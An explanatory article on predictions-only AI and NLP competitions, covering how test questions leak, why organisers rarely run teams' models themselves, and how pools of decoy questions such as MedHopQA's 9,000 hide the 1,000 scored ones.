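# Predictions-only AI competitions with decoy questions: leakage, compute limits and integrity

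## What does it mean to submit only predictions?

A shared task is a public competition in which research teams run their systems on the same test and the organisers score the results. The format is common in natural language processing, the field behind machine translation, search engines and chatbots, where some shared tasks date back to the 1980s. Other fields call it a challenge, a benchmark or an evaluation campaign. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) counted 67 shared tasks at three large conferences in 2020. The format's most famous success came in biology, where AlphaFold, an AI system, showed its accuracy in the CASP competition in 2020. Teams in CASP predict the shapes of proteins whose true structures only the organisers know.

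Researchers who test their own methods also choose the data and the measure, and their choices tend to favor the method even when nobody intends it. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, call this the "self-assessment trap". A shared task is meant to avoid it by having someone else choose the data and the measure.

In many shared tasks, each team runs its own system on the test questions and uploads only the answers, so the organisers never handle the system itself. This is called predictions-only submission. It suits competitions for large language models (the systems that power chatbots), because these models are often too big or too commercially valuable to hand over. However, the organisers must give the test questions to the teams. Some organisers therefore mix in decoys, which are questions that do not count towards the result and that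 teams cannot tell apart from those that do.

### From a written question to a place in the ranking

An invented example is the question "Which chromosome contains the gene responsible for cystic fibrosis?" Answering it takes two steps, first identifying the gene (CFTR) and then finding its chromosome (7).

Ideally, someone who knows the subject writes the question. In BioASQ, a long-running competition in biomedical question answering, a trained team of experts writes five batches of questions a year, with about 100 new questions in each. According to *BioASQ Synergy*, the experts supply each question with the expected answer and relevant articles and passages from the medical literature. The correct answers that the organisers hold and use for scoring are called gold answers, and together they form the answer key. Here the gold answer is "chromosome 7".

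TREC, a series of shared tasks on search run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, follows a typical calendar. Teams receive training material in the spring and build their systems on it. The organizers release the test questions, without answers, only at the end, and teams usually have two to three weeks to send in their results. The cystic fibrosis question is one line in the file they receive, with an identifier beside it.

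The team chooses how its system answers the question. The system might search the web, consult a commercial model, or put the question to five models and take a vote. It then writes "7" next to the identifier and moves on to the next line. A run is one complete set of answers from one version of a team's system, so a team that wants to compare two versions submits two runs. TREC's *Change Detection 2026 guidelines* show what a run file looks like. The team fills in the whole file, which starts with the run's name, a label of "manual" or "automatic", a list of the language models involved and a free-text description, followed by the results.

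The file goes to a competition platform, a website that registers teams, stores the data, takes in submissions and publishes results. One free, open-source example is Codabench, which reported 519 new public competitions in 2025 and more than 1,000 submissions a day by December. The organisers upload the answer key as "reference data". Pavão (2023) explains in *Hands-on tutorial on how to create your own challenge or benchmark* that only the scoring program, a script the organisers write, can read it. The script compares each answer with the gold answer and writes the totals to a small file. The sample file in Codabench's *Competition Bundle Structure* gives an accuracy of 0.886. The platform shows that number in the matching column of the leaderboard, the table that ranks the runs.

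Even this last step can be disputed. A script that compares strings letter by letter would mark "7" wrong against "chromosome 7", so organisers often add accepted variants to the key. The organisers of MedHopQA, a 2025 medical question-answering competition, did not publish their list of variants. *Ensemble multi-retrieval methodologies with reasoning model decision in multi-step biomedical QA*, a paper by one of the teams, therefore reports scores from a simpler matching rule and treats them as a lower bound on the official scores.

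A single question also gives little evidence of how accurate a system is. *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for classification problems: if the best system will get a fraction *E* of the answers wrong, the test needs at least 100/*E* examples. An error rate of 10% requires 1,000 examples, which gives the score a standard error of about one percentage point. An error rate of 1% requires 10,000.

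The software that does all this, feeding questions to a system, collecting its answers and scoring them, is the harness. In a predictions-only competition the harness comes in two halves with different owners. The organisers write the scoring half. Each team builds the half that puts the questions to the model, and with it decides how to word the prompt, what tools to allow, how many attempts to make and how much computing to spend. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, object to exactly this freedom, since choices as small as the order of the worked examples in a prompt can shift a model's score. A gap between two runs may then have little to do with the models. (If the purpose is to find the best complete system, prompt and tools included, the objection loses much of its force.)

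The split also means that organizers must trust teams to follow some rules. The TREC track on change detection requires systems to process a collection of news articles one day at a time, without access to later days. But teams can download the whole collection, and a run from a system that had used later articles could look ordinary.

### Answers, code or an endpoint

A team can submit only its system's answers, or it can give the organisers the system itself, as runnable code or as weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). It can also keep the system and give the organisers access through a hosted endpoint, an internet address that accepts questions and returns answers.

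| What the team hands over | Who sees the questions | Who pays for the computing | Who can repeat the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Every team | Each team | The team; the organisers can only rescore the file |
| Code or weights | The organisers, and the system while it runs | The organisers | The organisers, and anyone who gets a copy of the package |
| Access to an endpoint | The organisers and whoever operates the endpoint | The operator supplies the machines; the organisers may pay for each request | The organisers, while the same version stays online |

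Escalante and colleagues arrange competition designs in a hierarchy. At the lowest level, participants have everything except the test answers, and the organisers provide nothing to their algorithm. At higher levels, the organisers give participants less information and the submitted program more.

Saving money is a large part of the attraction of accepting only answers. Xu, Escalera and colleagues (2021) say in *Codabench* that organisers choose this form when they want participants to use their own computing resources. Comparing a few thousand short answers with a key costs almost nothing, whereas producing them may have required many expensive processors. However, the results are harder to reproduce, because organisers can rerun the scoring program and get the same score but cannot regenerate the answers. The team may not be able to regenerate them either if it relied on somebody else's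 model. For example, *UETQuintet at BioCreative IX -- MedHopQA* (2026) describes a system that uses two OpenAI models, which the company can change or retire. Outsiders have only the team's written description to work from, and Parra Escartín and colleagues list vague descriptions among the obstacles to replication.

A team that submits code usually packs it in a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The organisers run the container on their own machines and feed it the test. This protects the questions only if the program cannot send them out. To prevent that, the organisers of the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) run submissions on a private test set, using servers with no internet connection. Each submission has up to one hour per problem on a machine with eight graphics processors. The limit is the same for every team, and whoever supplies the servers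 pays for the computing. Language-model competitions can work this way too. *Overview of the ClinIQLink 2025 Shared Task on Medical Question-Answering* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes a medical test on which the organisers ran the teams' containers.

With an endpoint, the model stays on its operator's servers and the organisers' own program sends it the questions. Other teams never see the questions, but the operator can in principle read them, since they must reach its machines before the model can answer. Cruz and Aji would have the team commit to one version in advance and have the organisers send everything within a fixed window, with limits on requests and a log of the exchange. They acknowledge that an endpoint may still change during the window or pass requests through undisclosed components, and that the team's commitment gives no way to detect this. They suggest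 sending a few questions twice, which can expose an unstable system, and they want endpoint results reported separately, as weaker evidence than results from models that the organisers ran.

### How a test leaks

Leakage is any route by which information about the test reaches a system or its builders before scoring. Four kinds matter here, and a defence against one often does nothing to prevent the others.

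The most obvious risk is that the gold answers leak. An organiser might put the answer file in the public folder by mistake, and a team might download it. Organisers have sometimes given teams access to the answers on purpose. In its 2017 track on "dynamic domain" search, TREC gave teams a file containing the full ground truth, because a program called the jig used it to give feedback to their systems. TREC told teams in the guidelines, in capital letters, not to read the file, and a team that did examine it had to label its run as manual.

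Teams can also answer the questions by hand. A team member could look up cystic fibrosis, find the chromosome and type "7" into the file. TREC accepts runs with human involvement if the team discloses it, and its table of 2024 retrieval runs has a column for this. But teams report this themselves, and a submitted "7" doesn't show whether it came from a person or a model.

Returned scores can also leak information about the test. A team can change an answer from "7" to "12", resubmit the file and see whether the score drops. Stolovitzky and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of submissions and banning extra accounts, which would let a team get around the limit. Even a team that never works out any single answer may gradually fit its system to this particular test better than to the task, by keeping whichever changes raise the score. This is called adaptive overfitting, and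 it can happen without any intent to cheat.

The remaining kind is contamination, in which test questions or answers enter a model's training data. For example, a web crawler may copy the question file from a public page, and a later model may train on the copy. Contamination can also happen before a competition, if the organisers borrow questions from a quiz that is already online. Training on an encyclopaedia article about cystic fibrosis does not count as contamination, because the question is meant to test that knowledge. Escalante and colleagues therefore advise organisers to look for data that is new to participants and their models.

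By itself, hiding the answer key only keeps the gold answers from getting out directly. Participants can still answer the questions by hand, and each returned score reveals a little about the key because the scoring program computes scores from it. Hiding the key helps somewhat against contamination by keeping the gold answers out of training data, but the questions can still get in, and anyone who has worked out the answers can post them with the questions.

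Code submission prevents hand-answering when the test goes only to the organisers' machines, because nobody on the team sees the questions. In a predictions-only competition, teams run their own systems, so they must receive the questions in readable form and have them until the deadline. The organisers can still hide which questions count by mixing them with decoys. The MedHopQA organisers, for example, placed 1,000 scored questions in a public set of 10,000.

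## What stops organisers from running every team's model themselves?

Organisers who run every system on their own machines don't need decoys, and some very large competitions work this way. The competition site Kaggle ran teams' programs on unpublished problems for the third AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO 3), which attracted more than 4,000 teams in 2026, according to *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*.

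Organisers who run every team's model themselves can only admit systems that fit on their machines, finish in the time allowed and run without help from the people who built them. They must also exclude any system that depends on a model the team does not have a copy of. Many systems that teams build from language models fail at least one of these conditions.

### Memory and storage

To run a language model at a useful speed, a machine needs to hold all of the model's parameters in memory. In the usual 16-bit format, each parameter takes up two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 GB. The H100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in data centres, has 80 GB of memory, so this model needs two of them.

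Teams can shrink a model by quantisation, which means storing each number less precisely. At 4 bits per number, the same model takes up 35 GB and fits on a single H100. However, the rounding can change some answers, so a team that tuned its system around the 16-bit version would be entering a slightly different system.

The machine also needs memory for intermediate results, which grow with the length of the text the model is processing. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an AIMO 3 entry built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 117 billion parameters. The model's compressed weights filled about 75 GB of memory on the single H100 the competition provided. The remaining 5 GB had to hold the intermediate results of eight simultaneous attempts at each problem.

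Systems that combine several models need even more memory. If a team puts each question to five models of 70 billion parameters and takes a vote, the weights take up 700 GB at 16 bits, which requires nine H100s. The organisers could load the models one after another on a smaller machine, but the run would take longer. If the machine has no internet connection, a system that looks things up must be submitted with the documents it searches.

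The organisers would also have to receive and store the models. Forty-eight runs with 140 GB of weights each would take up 6.7 TB, or less if some runs share a model. Uploading 140 GB at 100 megabits per second would take a team about three hours, and replacing the file later would take another three.

### Running time

If a competition receives 48 runs, the test has 1,000 questions and a system takes 30 seconds to answer each one, running them all takes 48 × 1,000 × 30 = 1,440,000 seconds, or 400 machine-hours. One machine would need almost 17 days and eight machines about two. Many universities have a computing cluster that could handle this, so running time would rarely rule out code submission for simple systems, leaving aside I/O and staff problems.

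The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 30 seconds per question. A system that searches for sources, reads them and checks its own draft might take five minutes per question, which turns 400 hours into 4,000. Crashes add to the total because a program that fails at question 900 has already used seven and a half hours, even at 30 seconds per question. In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, where programs judge how reliably a mathematical model reasons, the hidden test has 30 problems. At up to an hour per problem, one submission could occupy a machine with eight GPUs for 30 hours. The organisers expect 20 to 40 good submissions, so scoring each once could take 600 to 1,200 hours on such a machine.

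Organisers fix the hardware and running time in advance to limit how much computing each team's model uses. In a Kaggle "code competition", each team submits a notebook (a file of code that runs from top to bottom), and Kaggle runs it under the same limits for everyone. For AIMO 3, Nitarach lists these limits as one H100 GPU, five hours for 50 problems (an average of six minutes each) and no calls to outside services.

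ARC Prize, which runs competitions on abstract puzzles, also uses Kaggle. Its 2025 competition allowed four L4s (a smaller type of GPU) and 12 hours for 240 puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026). For one track of the 2026 competition, in which programs play unfamiliar games, ARC Prize offers a choice of two T4s, one P100 or one RTX 6000. Two T4s have 32 GB of memory in total, just short of the 35 GB that a 70-billion-parameter model needs at 4 bits. The RTX 6000 can run gpt-oss-120b, but in *GPT OSS on Kaggle* ARC Prize warns that the model runs slowly and advises teams to use it only for selected decisions.

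Someone still has to pay for the computing. The best entry of 2025 cost $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), or about $48 for 240 puzzles. The competition received 15,154 entries. If each had cost as much, the bill would have been roughly $730,000, though the true figure is probably lower because many entries will have crashed or finished early. A workshop run by a few academics has far fewer resources than Kaggle.

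A time limit also affects what the competition measures. When Nitarach raised the number of attempts per problem from eight to 32 with a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, the score fell from an average of 31 out of 50 to 26. More attempts should make a vote more reliable, but each attempt had less time. Nitarach also submitted one unchanged system 21 times and received scores between 34 and 42. Some of that spread comes from the model's randomness, and Nitarach attributes part of it to the varying performance of shared hardware.

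In the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, Nakago (2026), another AIMO 3 participant, puts much of the blame on time management. The problems arrived one at a time in random order, so a program had to decide how long to spend on each without knowing what was still to come. Nakago argues that the contest rewarded risky strategies, because only the very top scores won prizes, and suggests showing programs all the problems at the start. Identical machines make a competition fairer in one respect, but a team that solves three or four more problems than another doesn't necessarily have the better system.

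### Foreign code and the people who must run it

A submitted container runs code written by strangers. It could send the test questions back to the team, read the answer key if the organisers left it accessible, or attack other computers on the network. This could happen even if the team is honest, because someone else may have tampered with a software library the team uses. Even a file of weights can be dangerous, because some common formats can run code when a program loads the file.

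Even if organisers cut the internet connection, as Kaggle does for ARC Prize, information can still leak through whatever they send back to teams. If a team's program prints each question before answering it, the questions end up in the error log, where the team can read them if it receives the log. Organisers can withhold the logs, but then the team has to guess what went wrong or a member of staff has to find out for it.

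Kaggle reduces the problem by running each notebook twice. The first run checks that the code executes without errors, and the team can see the outcome. Kaggle runs the notebook on the hidden test and returns a score only after the team enters it in the competition. The first run catches missing files and incompatible software before the hidden test is used. It can't catch everything, since a hidden question may be longer or more unusual than any in the public sample.

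The 2022 PhysioNet Challenge shows how often submitted code fails. The task in that year's edition of the annual medical data competition was to detect heart murmurs in sound recordings. Reyna, Kiarashi and colleagues (2023), in *Heart murmur detection from phonocardiogram recordings*, report that each entry could use 8 virtual processors, 52 GB of memory, 50 GB of disk space and, on request, a GPU with 16 GB. Teams also submitted their training code, and the organisers trained every model themselves. They allowed 72 hours for training, or 48 with a GPU, and another 24 hours to run the trained model on either of the two hidden sets. One entry could therefore occupy a machine for four days before the team saw a score.

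These limits suited programs that classify heart sounds, but a 70-billion-parameter model would not have fitted on the disk at 16 bits per parameter, or in the GPU's memory even at 4 bits.

The organisers received 779 entries from 87 teams. Although they had supplied working examples in two programming languages, 306 of the entries (39%) failed to train or run because of errors in the code. If each failure had taken a member of staff half an hour, the total would have been 153 hours, or almost four working weeks. By the end, 58 teams had an entry that ran on the first hidden set, and 53 of them could be scored on everything.

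Because the organisers had the programs and not just files of answers, they could test whether each program really learned from its data. They scrambled the labels in part of the training data and trained the 53 programs again. The score of a program that learns from its data should then drop, but 18 programs crashed or scored at least as well as before. Reyna and colleagues had not announced the check, so they did not disqualify these teams.

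Code submission is slow for teams as well. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, members of the winning team in the 2025 round of the mathematical olympiad submitted a model each evening and waited five hours for the result on 50 problems. Colleagues in other time zones spent the next day changing the model. A team working with public questions on its own computer can spot a formatting mistake after the first answer.

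### Models that no team can hand over

More memory, time and staff would ease all of the difficulties so far, but would not help organisers run a system that calls a commercial model such as GPT or Claude. The team rents access to the model and does not have its weights, so it can package only the prompts, the search code and the rules for choosing an answer. On a machine with no internet connection, the system cannot reach the model. ARC Prize's rules therefore exclude systems based on these services from the Kaggle evaluation.

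The organisers could open the connection for one provider only. The provider would then receive the questions, and someone would have to pay for the requests. If the program used the team's account, the team might be able to read the questions in the account's records. The organisers could use their own account instead, but they would need one for each provider and still couldn't control changes to the model.

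Excluding commercial models can leave out the strongest systems. Nitarach cites a 2025 evaluation by OpenAI and the AIMO organisers in which commercial models, given enough computing power, solved all 50 problems of the second olympiad. The best open system on Kaggle solved 34. Part of that gap comes from the difference in computing power, so the scores don't reflect the models alone. But if a competition is meant to measure how well medical questions can be answered today, by any means, a ranking without commercial models would be less informative.

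Some teams own their weights but would rather not share them. Even if the upload is confidential, a company that sells its model has to trust the organisers with a valuable file. ClinIQLink did not require participants to publish their systems, whereas ARC Prize gives prizes only to teams that release their code.

### One working entry from 43 registrations

ClinIQLink 2025, the medical competition in which organisers ran the teams' containers, came closest to testing code submission on the kind of system that MedHopQA attracted. Its organisers, from the US National Library of Medicine, tested how accurately language models answer medical questions at the level of a general practitioner. They generated question-answer pairs from medical texts and paid medical students to check them. The final test had 4,978 questions in seven formats, from true/false to finding the faulty step in a chain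 of reasoning. The organisers kept it private so they could reuse it.

Colelough and colleagues describe two places where a container could run. Codabench handled systems of up to 10 GB. Teams sent larger or more demanding systems directly to the organisers, who ran them on Zaratan, a computing cluster at the University of Maryland. At 16 bits, 10 GB holds a model of only 5 billion parameters, so most competitive systems would have had to run on Zaratan. A notice by Colelough (2025), in *ClinIQLink @ BIONLP @ ACL 2025*, invited teams to request access for models of between 10 and 750 GB. The upper limit is more than five times the size of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

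According to ClinIQLink, teams could use any training data and any tools, including a library of documents for the system to search, as long as everything ran from start to finish in the organisers' environment. Each team could make three submissions and had to write a short paper. The organisers released the testing framework on March 10 and later extended the deadline to May 5. The extension notice also announced clearer submission instructions, which suggests that some teams had found the original ones difficult.

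Forty-three participants registered, but only one team, Preceptor AI, submitted a system that ran. It contributed three runs. In the run that its paper describes, one model drafted an answer from up to 20 retrieved passages and a second model checked each claim, for up to four rounds. The team's best run was simpler, using a 32-billion-parameter model and no retrieval. It scored 0.512 overall and came sixth of 25 entries on the leaderboard.

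The other 22 entries were open models that the organisers ran themselves as baselines. They included Llama 3.3 70B, which came first with 0.541. So the organisers had working software and machines that could run large models, but they didn't have other people's systems to run.

The baselines also show how a harness can give a model a misleading score. Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 79% of the true/false questions and 77.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version trained to reason at length before answering, scored zero on both, although random guessing would have got about half of the true/false questions right. Colelough and colleagues found that the model had produced long reasoning with an unclear or missing final answer, and the scoring script, which required a fixed format, could not extract one. All 813 of its true/false responses and 624 of its 714 list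 responses were invalid. Its overall score was 0.167, the lowest on the leaderboard. A smaller reasoning model from the same family got 6.8% on true/false, apparently for the same reason.

Preceptor AI's main run in ClinIQLink scored 4.7% on multiple-choice questions, far below what guessing among four options would give. The organisers' explanation is that the team had not tuned it for such formats. A team looking at the output file could have fixed this in minutes by adding a step that extracts the final answer. When teams submit only answers, they have that file before they upload it. With code submission, the organisers may be the first to see the output on the real test, and they cannot repair it for one team without being unfair to the rest. ClinIQLink did publish sample questions and its scoring software, so a careful team could have caught the fault before submitting.

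### Does asking for code drive teams away?

MedHopQA, which asked only for answers, had 13 submitting teams in the same year, about a dozen more than ClinIQLink, which asked for code. Both competitions were about medicine, allowed any kind of language model, and were attached to academic workshops. The code requirement may explain the difference in the number of teams.

The comparison points that way, but it is not a controlled test, because the two competitions had different questions, deadlines, publicity and communities. Registering is quick and carries no commitment, and the 42 participants who dropped out left no record of why. Some may have wanted only the sample data, and others may have given up because of the seven formats or the required paper. A better test would offer both forms of submission in one competition and either let teams choose or assign teams at random.

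HalluScoring 2026 asked for code and still attracted 13 teams, ten of which wrote papers about their systems. The task was to detect hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements that a language model presents as fact, in Arabic answers. The organisers gave teams a notebook template with set procedures for loading the model, running it and writing the output (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026, *Halluscoring 2026*). Teams filled in the template, and the organisers ran the notebooks on hidden tests of between 200 and 1,600 items.

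The organisers made this manageable by restricting entries. Teams had to start from an openly available model with no more than 13 billion parameters, and could not use search or retrieval during the test. A model with 13 billion parameters needs 26 GB at 16 bits, so one large GPU is enough. Alansari and colleagues mention a 48 GB GPU for producing the dataset, but do not specify the machine that ran the notebooks. They also do not report how many notebooks failed, so the failure rate cannot be compared with PhysioNet's 39%.

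Running the notebooks also let the organisers control what a system saw and when. In two of the four subtasks, a system first judged whether an answer contained a hallucination and then picked the correct answer from six options. The organisers scored systems both with and without the options available during the first step. On general knowledge, the teams averaged about 79 points out of 100 with the options and 68 without them. In a predictions-only competition, each team would have had the options in its file from the beginning, and the organisers would have had to trust it not to use them in the first step.

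The larger code competitions suggest that teams will accept a good deal of inconvenience if the organisers make it worthwhile.

| Competition | What teams submitted | Main limits on a system | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedHopQA 2025 | Answers | Whatever the team could run or rent | 13 |
| ClinIQLink 2025 | Containers | 10 GB on Codabench, up to 750 GB by request | 1 (43 registered) |
| HalluScoring 2026 | Notebooks | 13 billion parameters, no retrieval | 13 |
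| PhysioNet 2022 | Containers, with training code | 50 GB of disk, 16 GB GPU | 87 (53 with working final code) |
| ARC Prize 2025 | Notebooks | Four L4s, 12 hours, no internet | 1,455 |
| AIMO 3 (2026) | Notebooks | One H100, five hours, no outside services | More than 4,000 |

Money explains some of the difference. Nakago puts the overall prize for AIMO 3 at about $1.5 million, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists $700,000 for one track in 2026. Kaggle also gives every team the same ready-made environment, which thousands of people already know how to use. PhysioNet lacked Kaggle's environment and scale, but 2022 was its 23rd challenge, and its tasks needed only small models. ClinIQLink asked teams to package large systems for an unfamiliar machine in return for a place on a leaderboard and a workshop paper.

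HalluScoring's limits would have excluded some of MedHopQA's participants. UETQuintet's system, for example, relied on two OpenAI models, so the team had no weights to put in a notebook. Organisers can include a system like that only if they let the questions leave their machines.

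## How does a competition hide its test questions among decoys?

Organisers can release the questions without revealing which ones count towards the score. A team that wants to look up answers by hand then has to do so for the whole pool, because it cannot tell the real questions from the decoys.

### Padding a test with photographs

Kaggle used this method before large language models existed, in a 2013 contest where programs sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, into ten categories such as frogs, horses and trucks. The test set contained 300,000 images, according to *Image Classification (CIFAR-10) on Kaggle*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Kaggle scored 10,000 of them and included the other 290,000 only to make it hard to cheat by labelling the test by hand.

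Hand labelling was a realistic worry because most people can tell a frog from a truck even in a tiny picture, while *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011) reported that the best programs of the time were about 80% accurate. At four seconds per image, one person could label 10,000 images in about 11 hours, but 300,000 would take about 333 hours.

CIFAR-10 and its labels had also been public for years, so a team could have searched the 300,000 files for exact copies of the official test images and ignored the rest. Kaggle therefore altered the official images slightly so that the files no longer matched. Organisers who use decoys have to consider this shortcut, because a team that can identify the scored items without answering them doesn't need to label the decoys.

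The Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, offered $1 million for a program that predicted people's film ratings 10% more accurately than Netflix's own. Teams submitted predictions for roughly 2.8 million ratings. About half of these ratings determined the score on the public leaderboard and the other half decided the prize, and Netflix did not reveal which ratings were in which half. None of the ratings was a decoy, because each counted towards one of the two scores. Netflix hid the split to stop teams from winning by adaptive overfitting, since a program tuned to the public score would gain little on the other half.

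The split affected who won. In July 2009, a team called The Ensemble was very slightly ahead of BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos on the public half, but the two teams tied on the half that decided the prize. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

### Writing the questions that count

MedHopQA, a competition for language models, padded its test set with decoys, as Kaggle had done. It was one of three tracks at BioCreative IX, held in Montreal in August 2025. BioCreative is a series of competitions and workshops on extracting information from biomedical text. MedHopQA's organisers came from the US National Library of Medicine, which also ran ClinIQLink that year.

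The "hop" in the name is a step from one source to another. *Overview of the MedHopQA track at BioCreative IX* (2025) explains that the organisers based each question on two linked Wikipedia pages, so that a system has to combine information from both. In *UETQuintet at BioCreative IX*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2026) give an example with the same two steps as the cystic fibrosis question. Their example asks which chromosome carries the gene most often responsible, in people of Celtic descent, for hereditary hemochromatosis, a disease in which the body absorbs too much iron.

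Other questions connect facts in odder ways. Abdel-Salam, Adewunmi and Abayomi (2025), in *CaresAI at BioCreative IX Track 1*, quote one that asks which actor in *Driftwood*, a 1947 film that involves Rocky Mountain spotted fever, was born in Virginia City, Nevada.

The organisers wanted answers of no more than three words, with an optional longer explanation of the reasoning. They avoided multiple choice because a model can sometimes find the right option by ruling out the others. Open answers also make the 9,000 unscored decoys easier to produce, since nobody has to invent three plausible wrong options for each one.

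According to *MedHopQA*, the organisers' later paper on the benchmark, people wrote the scored questions and their answers, sorted them and verified them repeatedly, and a language model acting as a judge also checked them. The organisers then added synonyms from the reference databases MONDO (diseases), NCBI Gene (genes) and NCBI Taxonomy (organisms). This care is worthwhile because a wrong gold answer lowers the score of every team that answered the question correctly by 0.1 percentage points.

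A system can sometimes answer a question written from two pages in one step, for example when its model has already learned where the hemochromatosis gene lies. *MedHopper* (Taktashov, Biziukova and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts questions by the strategy they seem to need. It sent 73% of the test questions to its two simplest strategies and 26% to the one that proceeds hop by hop. The team suspects that its sorting was too cautious, and there are no official labels to compare it with. When the team replaced the hop-by-hop procedure with a single search, the share of correct answers fell from 55% to 50%. The hops therefore helped with some questions, but the system could have reached most of its correct answers without them.

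MedHopQA teams received only 45 development questions, each with a short and a long answer, though they could train on any other data. BioASQ, which can draw on more than a decade of earlier rounds, gave its 2025 participants 5,389 past questions with answers. The MedHopQA organisers had no such archive, and they could no longer score teams on any question they published with its answer.

Forty-five questions are enough to show teams the format but too few to compare similar systems. The winning team, DMIS Lab from Korea University, reports in *Ensemble multi-retrieval methodologies with reasoning model decision in multi-step biomedical QA* that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 60% of the questions correctly without looking anything up. Two versions that searched Wikipedia reached 82% and 87%, a difference of about two questions.

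### Where decoys can come from

A decoy has to look like a scored question, but nobody grades the answers to it. Organisers can therefore skip the slowest part of the work, establishing the correct answer and listing its acceptable variants. This makes it practical to have a high pool ratio, which is the size of the pool divided by the number of scored questions. The ratio was 10 in MedHopQA and 30 in Kaggle's contest.

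Organisers could take decoys from an old dataset at almost no cost, but teams could find the originals online and rule them out. A language model could write thousands of questions from similar Wikipedia pages, though its phrasing may be more uniform than that of human writers. Drafts that failed the checks have the right style because the same people wrote them, but some failed because they were ambiguous or had no clear answer, and a good system might detect this. The safest decoys would come from the same writers following the same rules, without the answer checks, but people would still have to write all 9,000.

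Organisers can test the mixture before releasing it by training a simple classifier to separate the scored questions from the decoys. If the classifier does clearly better than chance on questions it has not seen, the two groups differ in something like length, vocabulary or topic. A team would find the difference harder to spot because it does not know which questions are which, but it can learn what the real ones look like from the development questions.

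It is unclear where MedHopQA's 9,000 decoys came from. The organisers describe only the 1,000 scored question-answer pairs as "expert-curated". The DMIS Lab paper applies that description to all 10,000 pairs, which would mean that experts wrote the decoys too. The organisers are the better authority, because DMIS Lab received all the questions in a single file without answers and could not check how the organisers had produced each one. It also seems unlikely that the organisers would write and verify ten times as many questions as they planned to score. A source that took less work is more plausible, but this is a guess.

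It is also unclear whether the decoys have gold answers. The competition doesn't need them, but if they exist, the organisers could later retire the first 1,000 questions and score a different part of the same pool.

The questions that teams quote in their papers do not clearly identify the decoys either. Abdel-Salam and colleagues list a few that their model answered at too much length. One asks which protein builds up in familial British dementia, a rare inherited disease. Another asks for a risk factor shared by ectopic pregnancy and "gastrointestinal diseases". The second is much vaguer, so it may be a decoy or just a weaker test question.

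### Mixing, numbering and releasing the pool

The organisers next have to remove every trace of where a question came from. If they added the decoys at the end of the file, or numbered the scored questions from 1 to 1,000, a team would immediately spot the decoys. Smaller traces can be just as revealing, such as machine-written questions that use a different style of quotation mark or have a space at the end of each line. Organisers therefore run all the questions through the same clean-up program, shuffle them and give each a new random number. They keep a private table linking the new numbers of the scored questions to the gold answers.

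If the cystic fibrosis question from the beginning of this account becomes number 482913, a team can't tell from the number whether the question counts. MedHopQA's real identifiers look similar. Taktashov and colleagues quote ten, including 136660 and 926927, and all have six digits, although numbering the questions from 1 to 10,000 would have needed at most five. Random numbering would produce this pattern.

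Anyone can download the MedHopQA pool, which comes without answers. In its call for participation, BioCreative told teams that the organisers had created 1,000 question-answer pairs, but did not mention decoys. Participants did find out, as Nguyen and colleagues and Abdel-Salam and colleagues both report that 1,000 of the 10,000 questions determined the score. This does little harm, because a team that knows nine out of ten questions are decoys still doesn't know which ones.

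The call set April 30, 2025 as the deadline for teams to commit and May 12 as the date for both the testing and the results. The testing seems to have happened later than planned, since DMIS Lab reports accessing the models for its official runs on June 1. These dates don't show how long teams had the questions, and so how much time they had to look up answers by hand.

The limit on runs is also uncertain. The organisers counted 48 official runs from 13 teams, or 3.7 per team on average, and Nguyen and colleagues submitted five. These figures are consistent with a limit of five per team but don't prove there was one.

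### Answering everything

A team that can't tell the scored questions from the decoys has to answer all of them. Organisers can enforce this with a program that rejects incomplete files. If they accept partial files, a team can answer half the pool and estimate from its score how many of the scored questions are in that half.

MedHopQA appears to have accepted submissions with blank or missing answers. Before their fifth run, Nguyen and colleagues went back to questions left unanswered because of processing errors, but their earlier runs had still received scores. A blank counts as a wrong answer only if the question is scored, and the team could not tell scored questions from decoys, so it had to fill every gap.

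On Codabench, the organisers can store the table of scored questions alongside the hidden answer key. The scoring program looks up the identifier on each line of a team's file and skips the line if the identifier is not in the table. It then divides the number of correct answers by 1,000, the number of scored questions, not by the full 10,000.

The scoring program must return only the totals. An error message such as "482913: expected chromosome 7" would reveal the answer to that question and show that it is scored rather than a decoy. Reporting how many answers the program checked in a partial file would be a less obvious mistake, because teams could use that number to find the scored questions even if all their answers were wrong.

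### Two ways of being right

MedHopQA scored each run in two ways. The stricter measure, Exact Match, is the share of questions on which the team's short answer matched an accepted answer. Abdel-Salam and colleagues explain that the scorer ignored capital letters, punctuation and articles, and allowed for some synonyms.

The second measure gives credit for the right biomedical concept even if the wording differs. It uses MedCPT, a model built for searching the medical literature, which can match different phrases that refer to the same thing. The organisers report this concept match as an F1 score, which combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it found.

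The five runs by Nguyen and colleagues, who competed as UETQuintet, show how the two measures can diverge. The team changed one or two things at a time.

| Run | What the team changed | String match | Concept match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First version, using short extracts from a search engine | 75.5% | 81.2% |
| 2 | Added Wikipedia text for yes/no questions | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 3 | Replaced answers with the title of the matching Wikipedia page | 81.1% | 83.6% |
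| 4 | Added Wikipedia text for the other questions | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| 5 | Filled gaps and tried a stronger model on some questions | 84.0% | 86.3% |

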